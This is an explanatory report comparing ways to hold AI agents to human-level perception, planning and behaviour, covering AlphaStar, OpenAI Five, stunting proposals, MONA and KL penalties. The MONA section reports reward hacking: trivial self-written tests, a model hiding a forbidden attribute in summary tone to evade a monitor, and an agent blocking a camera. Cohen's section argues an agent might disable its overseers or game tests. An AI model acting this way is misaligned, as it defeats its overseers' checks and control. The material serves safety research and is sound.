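Both of these still allow structured observation, in which the agent receives a list of objects and their properties. Under a stricter cap it receives only the screen image, so it has to recognise each unit, estimate its health from a coloured bar and cope when one unit hides another. Liu recalls that the StarCraft research toolkit of 2017 was designed to make agents play roughly this way, reading the screen and selecting units by clicking on them. The first learning agent to try it couldn't beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

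Liu also tested how much the interface matters, on the small problem of building up an economy at the start of a game. The agent had about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ possible actions with human-style controls, and about 17 million with the direct commands AlphaStar used. The agent with direct commands learned, while the other hardly improved. Because the interfaces differ in how the agent acts as well as in what it sees, the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from vision.

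Playing from the screen has since become practical. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays a range of three-dimensional games from the screen image, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. An agent like this has no access to the game's internal data, but it still receives every part of the image in equal detail.

To remove that advantage, a designer can make the image sharp only at a point the agent chooses. Justin Kerr and colleagues did something close to this in 2025 with EyeRobot, a robot arm paired with a mechanical eyeball that sees in most detail at the centre of its view. The arm learned by imitating human demonstrations. The eye learned by reinforcement, with a reward whenever the arm predicted the right movement from the eye's view, and it came to look at whatever the arm's task required. They wanted high resolution with little computation, and were not trying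 to make the robot fair to humans. Firestone cites work in which a humanlike fovea, the sharp centre of the retina, made image-recognition networks less easily confused by distorted pictures, so such a limit isn't always a handicap.

The strictest cap is also the most abstract. It limits how much of what the agent observes may influence what it does, measured in bits. The idea comes from the economist Christopher Sims, who in 2003 developed a theory of "rational inattention" to explain why people respond slowly and imprecisely to news that is freely available. In his account people have a limited capacity for information and use it where it does most good:

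$$\max_{p(a \mid o)} \; E[U(o,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(O;A) \le \kappa$$

Here $U(o,a)$ is how good action $a$ is when the observation is $o$, $p(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the agent takes that action on seeing $o$, and $\kappa$ is the cap. The quantity being capped is the mutual information between observations and actions:

$$I(O;A) = \sum_{o,a} p(o)\,p(a \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid o)}{p(a)}$$

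The fraction compares how often the agent takes an action after a particular observation with how often it takes that action overall. If the agent acts the same way whatever it observes, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and no information has passed from observation to action.

Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack any of eight bases, and the agent must choose one to defend. The agent needs $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information to be right every time. With no information, it can only guess and is right 12.5% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven bases, it can choose correctly about 63% of the time with one bit and about 86% with two.

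A designer can also charge the agent a price $\lambda$ for each bit instead of setting a fixed cap. The best policy then has the form

$$p(a \mid o) \propto p(a)\, 2^{\,U(o,a)/\lambda}$$

The agent starts from its usual habits, $p(a)$, and departs from them when the gain is large compared with the penalty for departing. This fairly describes a busy player who follows a memorised opening until something alarming appears.

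Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2025 that people act at about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing and playing video games, which gives a rough human figure to aim for. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions 7.5 times a second, so its actions could carry at most about 100 to 120 bits a second.

However, the formula has two weaknesses as a limit on perception. It limits an average, so an agent could act out of habit while nothing is happening and use far more than $\kappa$ bits in a fight, just as AlphaStar kept its average APM low in December 2018. It also measures the information leaving the agent, not the information entering it. A chess player with 35 legal moves can convey at most $\log_2 35 \approx 5.1$ bits with a move, however much thought went into it. Similarly, an agent could study the whole map and act on its conclusion with very few bits. To limit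 perception itself, the designer would have to put the bottleneck between the observation and everything that processes it.

### OpenAI Five's full view

OpenAI Five had only the loosest of these caps. Berner and colleagues report that it received about 16,000 values at every step, compared with about 1,000 for a chess program and 6,000 for a Go program. They took care to include only information that a human player could find, and they left out a few small things that humans can see. But the agents saw all of their information at every step, while a human has to click around the map and on individual heroes to find the same facts. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't believe it significantly biased the comparison with humans. They also chose this approach because drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times more computing power.

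One argument for limiting perception is that players don't always have time to look up the information available to them. In a fight between ten heroes, the useful facts include everyone's health, position and temporary effects, and these change while the player is checking them.

Teamwork adds to the advantage. A separate copy of OpenAI's network controlled each of the five heroes, and all five copies received nearly identical observations, so they didn't need to tell each other anything about the state of the game. Human teammates also share what their heroes can see, but they have to warn each other aloud because each of them looks at one part of the map at a time.

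A full view also affects speed. OpenAI Five's reaction time was close to the human average for a simple reaction, but it applied everywhere on the map at once. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, captain of the world champions OpenAI Five beat in 2019, complained afterwards of a machine "being able to out-reflex you over and over". He may have meant only that the agents reacted faster to complicated events than people can. But a player looking elsewhere when an attack begins would have the same impression even if the agent's reactions were no faster than his own.

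None of this shows that the bias was large. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games, and an agent that strong might have won most of them with a restricted view. Testing this would have required training another agent with such a view. A designer can restrict the view without drawing every frame by hiding out-of-view entries in a list of objects, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

### AlphaStar's camera

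DeepMind said in October 2019 that the revised AlphaStar had the same kind of constraints as human players, including a camera. Liu calls this camera "fake" because it hides much less than a screen does.

| | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, October 2019 | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible enemy units off screen | Full details | Owner and position, with few other details | Marks on the overview map |
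| Own units off screen | Full details | Full details | Marks on the overview map |
| Selecting own units off screen | Any set | Any set | Mainly groups prepared beforehand |
| Placing buildings off screen | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The camera hid what the enemy was doing elsewhere, but AlphaStar always received the exact health of every unit it owned. A human has to look at a distant base or notice an alert to learn that workers there are under attack, whereas AlphaStar's input showed their health falling. Vinyals and colleagues also acknowledge that the input included things people have to work out or remember, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades, the time until a unit can fire again, and units hidden behind others.

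Even so, the camera changed how the agent played. TLO, who had lost to the version without a camera, said that when he attacked in several places at once, the new version "doesn't always catch everything at the same time". The December agents seldom showed this human kind of failure.

The earlier camera prototype, which lost to MaNa on 24 January 2019, seems to have had a stricter interface. DeepMind described it as seeing only what was on screen and acting only within that view. MaNa beat it with repeated raids, flying a few units to the edge of its base and withdrawing them when its army came. The agent kept marching the whole army back and forth in response.

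Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The first is that the agent couldn't cope with the camera. It seemed worse than the earlier agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, as one would expect of a player that has to remember what it can't see. The second is that it had trained too little. It had as much training as the agents that beat TLO, which lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. The third is that every version had weaknesses a good player could exploit, and that MaNa found one only after five defeats.

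Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most, though he finds the other explanation hard to dismiss. DeepMind's comparison makes training time a less convincing explanation. DeepMind trained two new agents for a week, one with the camera and one without, against the existing league of strong opponents. Both passed 7,000 on its internal rating scale, well above its estimates for TLO and MaNa, and the camera agent was almost as strong as the other. The new agents evidently learned much more in a week against that league than the agents that faced TLO had learned in the same time.

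But the same figures are also a problem for DeepMind, which used them to argue that the full view hadn't decided the December matches. An agent that rated far above MaNa lost to him. Its rating came from games against other agents, so it could fail to reflect any weakness that those agents hadn't learned to exploit. The loss is therefore evidence of a general flaw, as is the behaviour of the agents that people later met on the public ladder, which kept using tactics that weren't working and crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks. The camera could still have made such a flaw worse. A single game isn't enough to separate these explanations, and the most useful rematch, between MaNa and a week-old agent without a camera, never took place.

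Vinyals and colleagues made a cleaner comparison later in 2019. Agents trained only to imitate human games played against the "Elite" bot, the strongest built-in opponent in the tests. Agents without the camera restriction won 96% of their games and agents with it won 87%, so the restriction more than tripled the losses, from 4% to 13%. The difference is about 220 points on the usual Elo scale, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict the share of points each will win.

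That is a substantial handicap, but it applies to weak agents playing a weak opponent. DeepMind put the Elite bot at about the level of a gold-league player, far below a professional. The agents had copied human camera movements without ever practising, and DeepMind's January comparison suggests that practice removes most of the handicap. A camera may therefore hold back a fully trained agent less than the 2019 experiment implies. But the camera in that experiment left the agent's own units in full view, and a stricter one would probably have hurt performance more. Neither comparison measures the effect of giving a fully trained agent the same view as a human.

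### The terms of the Grok 5 match

In Elon Musk's challenge to T1, Grok 5 would face a much stricter limit on perception than either OpenAI Five or AlphaStar did. It would get only a camera's picture of the monitor and no data from inside the game, so it would have to find each champion and read each health bar itself, and it would see only one screenful at a time.

Musk allows the camera 20/20 vision, but a person sees that sharply only at the centre of gaze. A camera with 20/20 vision across the whole monitor takes in about 450 times as much fine detail at any moment as a player does. Grok could read the overview map, its own abilities and every health bar in the same frame, while a human would have to look from one to another. To match human eyes, the camera would need a small sharp region that Grok had to move around the screen, at most three or four times a second.

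The other terms are less settled. Sheep Esports reports that Grok's reaction time and click rate must match average human abilities, while International Business Times says the standard is a professional player. Musk also said that Grok would learn the game by reading and experimenting, without a game-specific training base. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* relays a report that xAI ran a "war room" to teach Grok the game, which may be hard to reconcile with Musk's statement.

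T1 has also lost the title it held when Musk challenged it. On 9 November 2026 it lost its world championship semi-final 3–1 to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming, according to Mein-MMO's *T1 scheitert bei den Worlds 2026, sorgt sogar bei Kommentatoren für Freudentränen* (2026).

T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, has said he wants both sides to have the same reaction speed, so that judgement and positioning decide the match. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的* reports his television discussion with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo. Lee Sedol warned that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker without limits on the machine's reactions. Faker answered that there would be such limits, because a machine that could dodge everything instantly would make the match meaningless. The terms Sheep Esports lists would leave Grok's judgement unrestricted, since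 none of them limits how much it may compute or how far ahead it may plan between clicks.

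## The view that planning and computation are the limits that matter

Leaving the machine's judgement unrestricted suits a match like T1's against Grok 5, but not someone who wants to keep an agent within human reach. For them, the main danger is what the agent can work out, and limits on its perception and actions don't reduce that ability.

The best-known example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recall in *MONA* that the move baffled top players, who first thought it was a blunder and only understood after the game that it was brilliant. A human assistant placed the stone on the board at human speed and in full view.

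AlphaGo's surprising moves did no harm, but an agent with a harmful plan could surprise people in the same way. Slow actions give an overseer time to step in, but that time helps only if the overseer can tell what the actions are for. An agent that plans further ahead than its overseers could carry out a harmful plan through steps that each look harmless.

People who hold this view can accept limits on speed, but they claim that such limits offer little protection without limits on the agent's thinking too.

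### Three proposals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "stunting" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He divides methods of controlling a very capable AI into those that shape its goals and those that restrict what it can do. Stunting is one of the latter, and limits the AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) summarizes the simplest version as running the AI on inferior hardware.

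According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom thought it would be hard to limit a system enough to stop it from improving itself and escaping control while still keeping it useful. He also warned that withholding information might not work, because a strong AI could infer a great deal from very little.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) turned the idea into a list of specific limits. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match a person's ability. They aim for a generally intelligent AI that is no more capable than an average person.

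| Resource | Their figure for people | Their proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most about $10^{15}$ bits | Never more than 10 GB, and preferably far less |
| Working memory | 7 ± 2 concepts | Two or three pointers to items in long-term storage |
| Memory access | No clear estimate | Slower retrieval than a person's |
| Processing time | Up to 100 ms for a complex image | A delay that grows with the difficulty of the task |
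| Operations per second | At most about $10^{17}$ | No more than a person's, plus limits on the algorithms |

The storage limit of 10 GB is much stricter than parity with the brain, at less than a ten-thousandth of the upper estimate for the brain's storage. It was set this low because a larger store could hold an offline copy of Wikipedia, and because an AI might store knowledge far more compactly than a brain does. Language models have since shown how compactly knowledge can be stored. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up only 4 GB and can answer questions on a wide range of subjects.

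For the processing delay they suggest Hick's law, under which the time a person takes to choose grows with the uncertainty of the choice:

$$T = a + bH, \qquad H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants measured in experiments. A choice between two equally likely options has $H = 1$ bit, and a choice among eight has 3 bits, so the part of the delay that depends on difficulty triples. But a delay limits thinking only if the agent stops computing while it waits.

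Trazzi and Yampolskiy don't think hardware limits are enough. They borrow Bostrom's distinction between speed superintelligence, which thinks as a person does but much faster, and quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast and far smarter. Slow hardware limits speed, but a system with better algorithms than the brain's could use the same number of operations and still out-think people. An AI could also buy computing power online. They therefore want built-in human biases, logs the AI can't erase, and software that prevents it from rewriting itself.

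The biases are the weakest part of the proposal. For example, Trazzi and Yampolskiy say the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, would keep the AI from successfully planning a takeover, but people have this bias and still carry out coups. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also acknowledge more basic problems: they assume an AI built by imitating the brain with neural networks, and it may be impossible for any system to be generally intelligent under such heavy constraints.

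Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made a narrower proposal in the journal *Science* in 2024. It concerns "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs), which they define as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Their main recommendation is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", as quoted in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a post by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked. They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

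Cohen explained the reasoning in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A very advanced reinforcement learner would be very good at obtaining reward. To obtain as much as possible over a long period, it would have to remove anything that might interrupt that reward, including people who could switch it off. He admits that this short version is "not quite careful enough" and that some long-term planners might be harmless or even magnificent, but he worries that nobody knows how to build those.

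He argues that developers can't settle the matter by testing. If they give a capable agent a real opportunity to escape, the agent may take it. If they give it a fake one, the test works only until an agent recognises it and behaves well to pass. Even years of successful results on weaker agents would not show how the first agent to recognise the test would behave given a real opportunity.

A law would need some measure of capability. Cohen suggests the amount of computation used in training, though he calls this measure crude. He would exempt systems that use too little computation to be dangerous and systems that purely imitate people. He says an imitator might need superhuman abilities to predict what a person would write, but it would use them to produce something about as competent as the person's own work. He concedes that retraining might redirect those hidden abilities towards another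 goal.

Under Cohen's proposal, an agent could therefore remember and calculate far more than a person and still be legal, as long as nobody had designed it to pursue distant goals.

### Depth, breadth, positions and reward horizon

A limit on planning can restrict at least four different things: how many steps ahead an agent considers (depth), how many alternatives it considers at each step (breadth), how many positions it examines in total before choosing, and how far into the future the rewards it is trained to pursue can lie (the reward horizon).

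Take a chess position in which each side always has 35 legal moves, and suppose a program looks four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. (Chess programmers call one side's move a ply.) If the program considers everything, it reaches

$$35^4 = 1{,}500{,}625$$

final positions. A person reaches the same depth by following a few lines. If she considers two promising moves at each turn, she reaches $2^4 = 16$ final positions, and examines 30 in all when the ones along the way are included. The program examines about 50,000 times as many at the same depth. It can't overlook anything the opponent could do within those four plies, while she will miss any strong reply that she dismissed as unpromising. A cap on depth alone therefore leaves the machine a huge advantage.

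A cap on positions doesn't determine depth either. An agent that considers $b$ moves at each turn and can afford $N$ final positions reaches a depth of

$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

With a budget of 1.5 million positions, an agent that considers all 35 moves reaches a depth of four. One that considers six moves reaches about eight, and one that considers only two reaches about twenty. Programs can also examine fewer positions without guessing which moves are good, by using a standard technique, alpha–beta pruning, to skip lines that can't affect the final choice. In the best case, it needs only $35^2 + 35^2 - 1 = 2{,}449$ final positions to reach the same decision as the full four-ply search.

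Limiting how many moves an agent considers can make it stronger. *CogniPlay* describes an experiment with the board game Othello in which a neural network discarded some of the moves at each level of a search. The narrowed search beat one that considered every move, presumably because more of its computation went to better moves. Good human players owe much of their skill to this kind of selection, so limiting an agent to a similar breadth may improve its play.

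The same limits on search have very different effects from game to game. Canaan and colleagues cite estimates of about 300 options per turn and 200 turns for Go, and about $10^{50}$ options per step and 36,000 steps for StarCraft. Four plies cover 2% of a game of Go, but searching them fully would end in about 8.1 billion positions. In StarCraft, four steps cover about 0.01% of the game, and no computer could list every option for even one of them.

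The reward horizon is a property of training, and an agent trained with a long one may not look ahead at all while it plays. Designers often set the horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward's value once for every step of delay. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and less than 0.003% at $\gamma = 0.9$. OpenAI experimented with the horizon when it trained OpenAI Five.

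AlphaStar didn't search through future positions during a match, so a cap on search depth would have changed nothing. Training had already adjusted its policy to favour actions that led to wins many minutes later. A cap would also have no effect on chess networks that choose moves without search.

Cohen has designed an agent with the opposite combination, a sophisticated planner with a short horizon. It works in a sealed room with a person and tries to maximize only the reward it receives during the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might accurately predict how its advice would affect the world outside, but it gets no reward for those effects. Cohen accepts that such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses because it couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency.

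The reward horizon probably matters most for safety, because it affects whether an agent has any reason to acquire power for later use. For someone who wants a chess opponent they can beat, the number of positions it examines matters more.

### What people can manage

Expert chess players search less deeply than many people imagine. *CogniPlay* cites studies in which the average depth levelled off at 4.8 to 5.3 plies for players rated about 2000, a strong club level. These are averages, and a player can look much further ahead when each side has only one sensible move.

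Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied how planning depth grows with expertise in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). People played a game of getting four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The researchers fitted a computer model of search to the players' moves and used it to estimate how far ahead they had looked. Stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app, and they overlooked fewer features of the board. The estimates depend on the model, since nobody can observe planning depth directly. Even so, the differences between players make it hard to choose a single human limit on planning depth, because a cap set at an expert's depth would let an agent plan further ahead than most people.

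The figures for working memory raise a similar problem. In 1956 George Miller estimated the limit at seven items, plus or minus two, and many psychologists now put it nearer four. Either way, the items are chunks of no fixed size. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's figure of two or three pointers has the same weakness, because a pointer can lead to a single fact or a whole library of chess openings.

Estimates of the brain's computation vary by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the signals they carry per second and the information in each signal:

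$$10^{11} \times 5{,}000 \times 100 \times 5 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

The roboticist Hans Moravec instead compared the retina with computer programs that do similar work and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He arrived at about $10^{14}$ instructions per second. (Trazzi and Yampolskiy give his figure as 100 million, which is too low by a factor of a million.)

In a 2020 review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith examined the evidence on how much computation it would take to match the brain's abilities. Estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms mostly fell between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than $10^{21}$.

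Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ simple operations per second. A cap at the level of a human brain could therefore mean a hundredth of one such chip or a million of them, depending on the estimate. Even a precise figure wouldn't establish parity in thinking, because Carlsmith's condition that the computer has the right software would still apply. A program worse than the brain's would need more computation to match a person, and a better one could exceed a person with less.

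These figures are rates, whereas Cohen's proposed threshold is a total for all of training. At $10^{15}$ operations per second, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first 30 years. Neither number limits how long a finished system may think about one problem. Osogami (2025) objects in *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* that measures of training computation miss agents whose ability comes from computation at run time.

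### Building a planner with a small search

The simplest limit on search is a node budget, which sets the maximum number of positions, or nodes, that a program can examine in the search tree. When the program reaches the maximum, it plays the best move it has found. A node budget is easier to reproduce than a time limit, because a faster computer examines more positions in a second. A program can also stop at a fixed depth.

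Limits on planning and computation make a program weaker without making it think like a person. A chess engine that examines only 30 positions often can't consider every legal next move, and it will waste most of its search unless it can judge well which moves deserve attention. *CogniPlay* calls depth limits and shorter search times artificial ways of tuning difficulty, and proposes a design that limits memory and breadth together.

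The proposed agent has an intuitive part and an analytical part. The intuitive part recognises patterns on the board and divides the legal moves into good and bad. If only one move looks good, the agent plays it without further analysis. Otherwise the analytical part investigates only the good moves.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gradually builds a tree of possible continuations. It follows a promising line, evaluates the resulting position, updates its estimate of every move along the line and repeats the process. An ordinary version keeps adding to the tree for as long as it runs, but a memory-bounded version can store only a fixed number of positions. Once full, it has to discard some before adding more, and may later have to work out a discarded line again, as a person might after forgetting one.

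The intuitive part learns from the analytical part's conclusions, but only in positions where it was unsure. The designers expect this to produce biases, because the agent never re-examines moves it confidently rejects.

*CogniPlay* describes work in progress and reports no games by the finished agent. It says only that limiting memory makes tree search slightly weaker, and that nobody has measured the effect on playing style. The designers plan to start with Renju, a five-in-a-row game, and test whether the agent chooses the same moves as people and whether observers find its play humanlike. The small loss of strength makes memory less promising as a safety limit, because if a program can forget most of its search and still play nearly as well, the limit would have to be very tight to bring it down to human strength.

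### Limiting the rewards an agent learns to pursue

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") limits the reward horizon. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent at step $i$ to maximise the total of its present and future rewards:

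$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA removes the future rewards and adds an overseer's opinion of the action:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The term $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward. The approval term $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but training rewards it only for plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. This ties the agent's foresight to a person's judgement, and nobody has to measure human planning depth to set the limit.

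The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for the number its code passed. Under ordinary training, the second reward also influenced how the tests were written, so the model learned to write correct but trivial ones that almost any code would pass. MONA trained each step only on its own reward. The model earned less reward under MONA but wrote better code, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

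In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet a monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information.

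The third setting was a small grid where an agent could push two boxes into a hole. The agent earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Blocking the camera was worthwhile for the second point if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent trained with a horizon of one step pushed in a single box, as intended. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the horizon lengthened.

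The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which it performed well and didn't cheat. In a real task, a designer would have to find such a horizon without knowing in advance what cheating looked like.

The method fails if actual outcomes influence the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval score. The agent soon learned to signal applicants' nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries.

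MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. And MONA doesn't remove abilities or habits that a model acquired before this training. It removes one incentive for long schemes, which is a weaker guarantee than making the model unable to carry them out.

### The cost in usefulness

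An obvious objection is that people build capable agents because they want the results of capable thinking. A limit that rules out harmful plans because people can't understand them also rules out excellent plans for the same reason. For example, Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand.

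They reply that the loss of performance is worth accepting only in some circumstances. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. In a task where the reward is an imperfect measure, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a way of exploiting a flaw in the measure, and people may not be able to tell which. The apparent loss of performance can then be an illusion. In the programming experiment, for example, the agent with the lower score did better work. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to justify the loss, except perhaps where even a rare hidden failure would be unacceptable.

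Cohen accepts that his rule would stop some agents that would have been safe. He says more research could narrow the range of prohibited systems, but he doesn't think regulators can wait for it.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, rejects limits on thinking more generally. He repeats Bostrom's points that stunting a system makes it less useful and that stunting it severely leaves someone else's system to take off. He would rather restrict what an AI may do and which dangerous facts it can obtain.

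In Luuk's simulation, agents search for useful discoveries by testing one idea at a time. An agent with intelligence $\beta$ picks a good idea with probability $\beta$ and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction $r$ of the ideas are good, its chance of success at each test is

$$\beta + (1 - \beta)r$$

When good ideas are rare, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ makes progress at most nine times as fast as one with $\beta = 0.1$. In one simulated digital setting, the first agent was 8.6 times as fast, but only 2.8 times as fast when approval delays were compulsory. When each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect chooser took about 95 times as long to finish.

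The model may understate the importance of thinking, because in it intelligence never makes a test quicker or unnecessary. Luuk lists the absence of discovery by reasoning alone as a limitation, and acknowledges that lowering intelligence substantially delayed progress in every scenario. But he argues that if an AI improves very quickly, nobody will be able to reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, other controls will have time to work. This dilemma is a problem mainly for limits that people impose too late. According to a summary published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom meant developers to apply stunting before a system became superintelligent. Cohen's ban would also apply early, before anyone built the agent.

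The worry about less careful competitors is harder to answer. *Superintelligence 13* says that limiting capabilities, like slowing down AI research, helps while people look for something better but isn't a solution in itself. It also says a limited system might still do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation. Cohen would try to restrain competitors through export controls on hardware and treaties with ways to verify compliance. Luuk's alternative faces the same pressure. He notes that companies want their agents to have broad powers and have an incentive to remove approval steps that slow them down.

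## The view that behaviour should be limited and not the abilities behind it

Most of the limits discussed so far require a designer to name an ability in advance and decide how much of it a person has. DeepMind capped AlphaStar's action rate and gave it a camera view, but the agent could still select any set of its units in one step and read the exact health of units it wasn't looking at. A designer who closes those two gaps may well have missed others.

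The alternative is to restrict the agent's behaviour and not its abilities. People have left detailed records of how they play, including many millions of online chess games. A designer can train a model on such records to predict what a person would do in a given situation, and then penalise the agent for acting differently.

Comparing an agent's behaviour with records of human play covers perception, action and thinking together. Human players react late to attacks that happen off screen, slow down in battles and overlook long combinations, so their records already reflect limits in all three. An agent that stays close to the records should show the same limits, including ones nobody thought to measure. The designer doesn't need to estimate how many operations a brain performs per second or decide whether a held key counts as one action or fifty.

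Staying close to human behaviour may also protect against a badly chosen reward. A commenter on the post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argues that if we doubt people will ever give reliable feedback on complex tasks, we have good reason to keep an agent near existing data.

### The KL penalty

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a person would take action $a$ in the current situation, according to the model of human play, and let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes it. The divergence is

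$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as the agent favours actions that people seldom take. It is infinite if the agent takes an action to which the model gives zero probability. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

A KL penalty is a training cost proportional to this divergence. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the agent the objective

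$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $u(\pi)$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy for a single decision is then

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{\,u(a)/\lambda}$$

This has the same form as the policy of a player with limited attention, except that the agent starts from human habits instead of its own.

Suppose a player has two possible moves. People choose the ordinary move 99% of the time and win half of those games. They choose the strange move 1% of the time and win 70% of those games.

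| Weight $\lambda$ | How often the agent plays the strange move | Agent's win rate | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 50.2% | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 6.9% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 35.5% | 57.1% | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 69.9% | 4.56 |

The agent plays almost exactly as people do under a heavy penalty, and wins no more often than they do. Under a light penalty, it gets nearly all the available reward but rarely makes the choice a person would.

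The result also depends on how much the strange move helps. If it won every game, the agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ would play it 60% of the time instead of 7%. A large enough gain can outweigh the penalty, so a designer who wants a firm limit can instead set a maximum divergence, often called a KL budget.

### How AlphaStar used human games

DeepMind first trained a network to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, roughly TLO's level. Vinyals and colleagues report that the resulting network ranked above 84% of players on the public ladder.

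The agent started reinforcement learning as a copy of the imitator, and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the imitator's behaviour. The team also summarised the strategy from a human game by listing the first 20 units and buildings the player had made, and everything that had appeared by the end. During training, the agent sometimes earned extra reward for following this summary. For the opening, the reward depended on the edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's.

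DeepMind did all this mainly to help the agent discover strategies, not to keep it within human limits. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them, but it can learn from human games that aircraft are worth building. Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical to good performance.

DeepMind evidently weighted the penalty so that the agent could become far stronger than the imitator it was supposed to stay near. The final agents averaged about 6,050 on the ladder's rating scale, compared with about 3,700 for the imitator.

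AlphaStar offers some support for the idea that imitating humans keeps an agent from using abilities that nobody limited. Vinyals and colleagues credit the human data with keeping AlphaStar from exploiting its unusual precision and freedom to select units. But they cite only TLO's general statement about how the agent felt to play against, and they report no experiment that measures how often it used either ability.

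### Chess programs that imitate people

Chess provides a cleaner test, because nearly all of a program's advantage is in thinking. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of neural networks each trained to predict the moves of players in a narrow band of ratings. Maia plays the move it predicts a person would be most likely to make, and doesn't look ahead.

Several successors have improved on its predictions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares them on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out opening moves and moves made in time trouble.

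| Program | Human moves predicted | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
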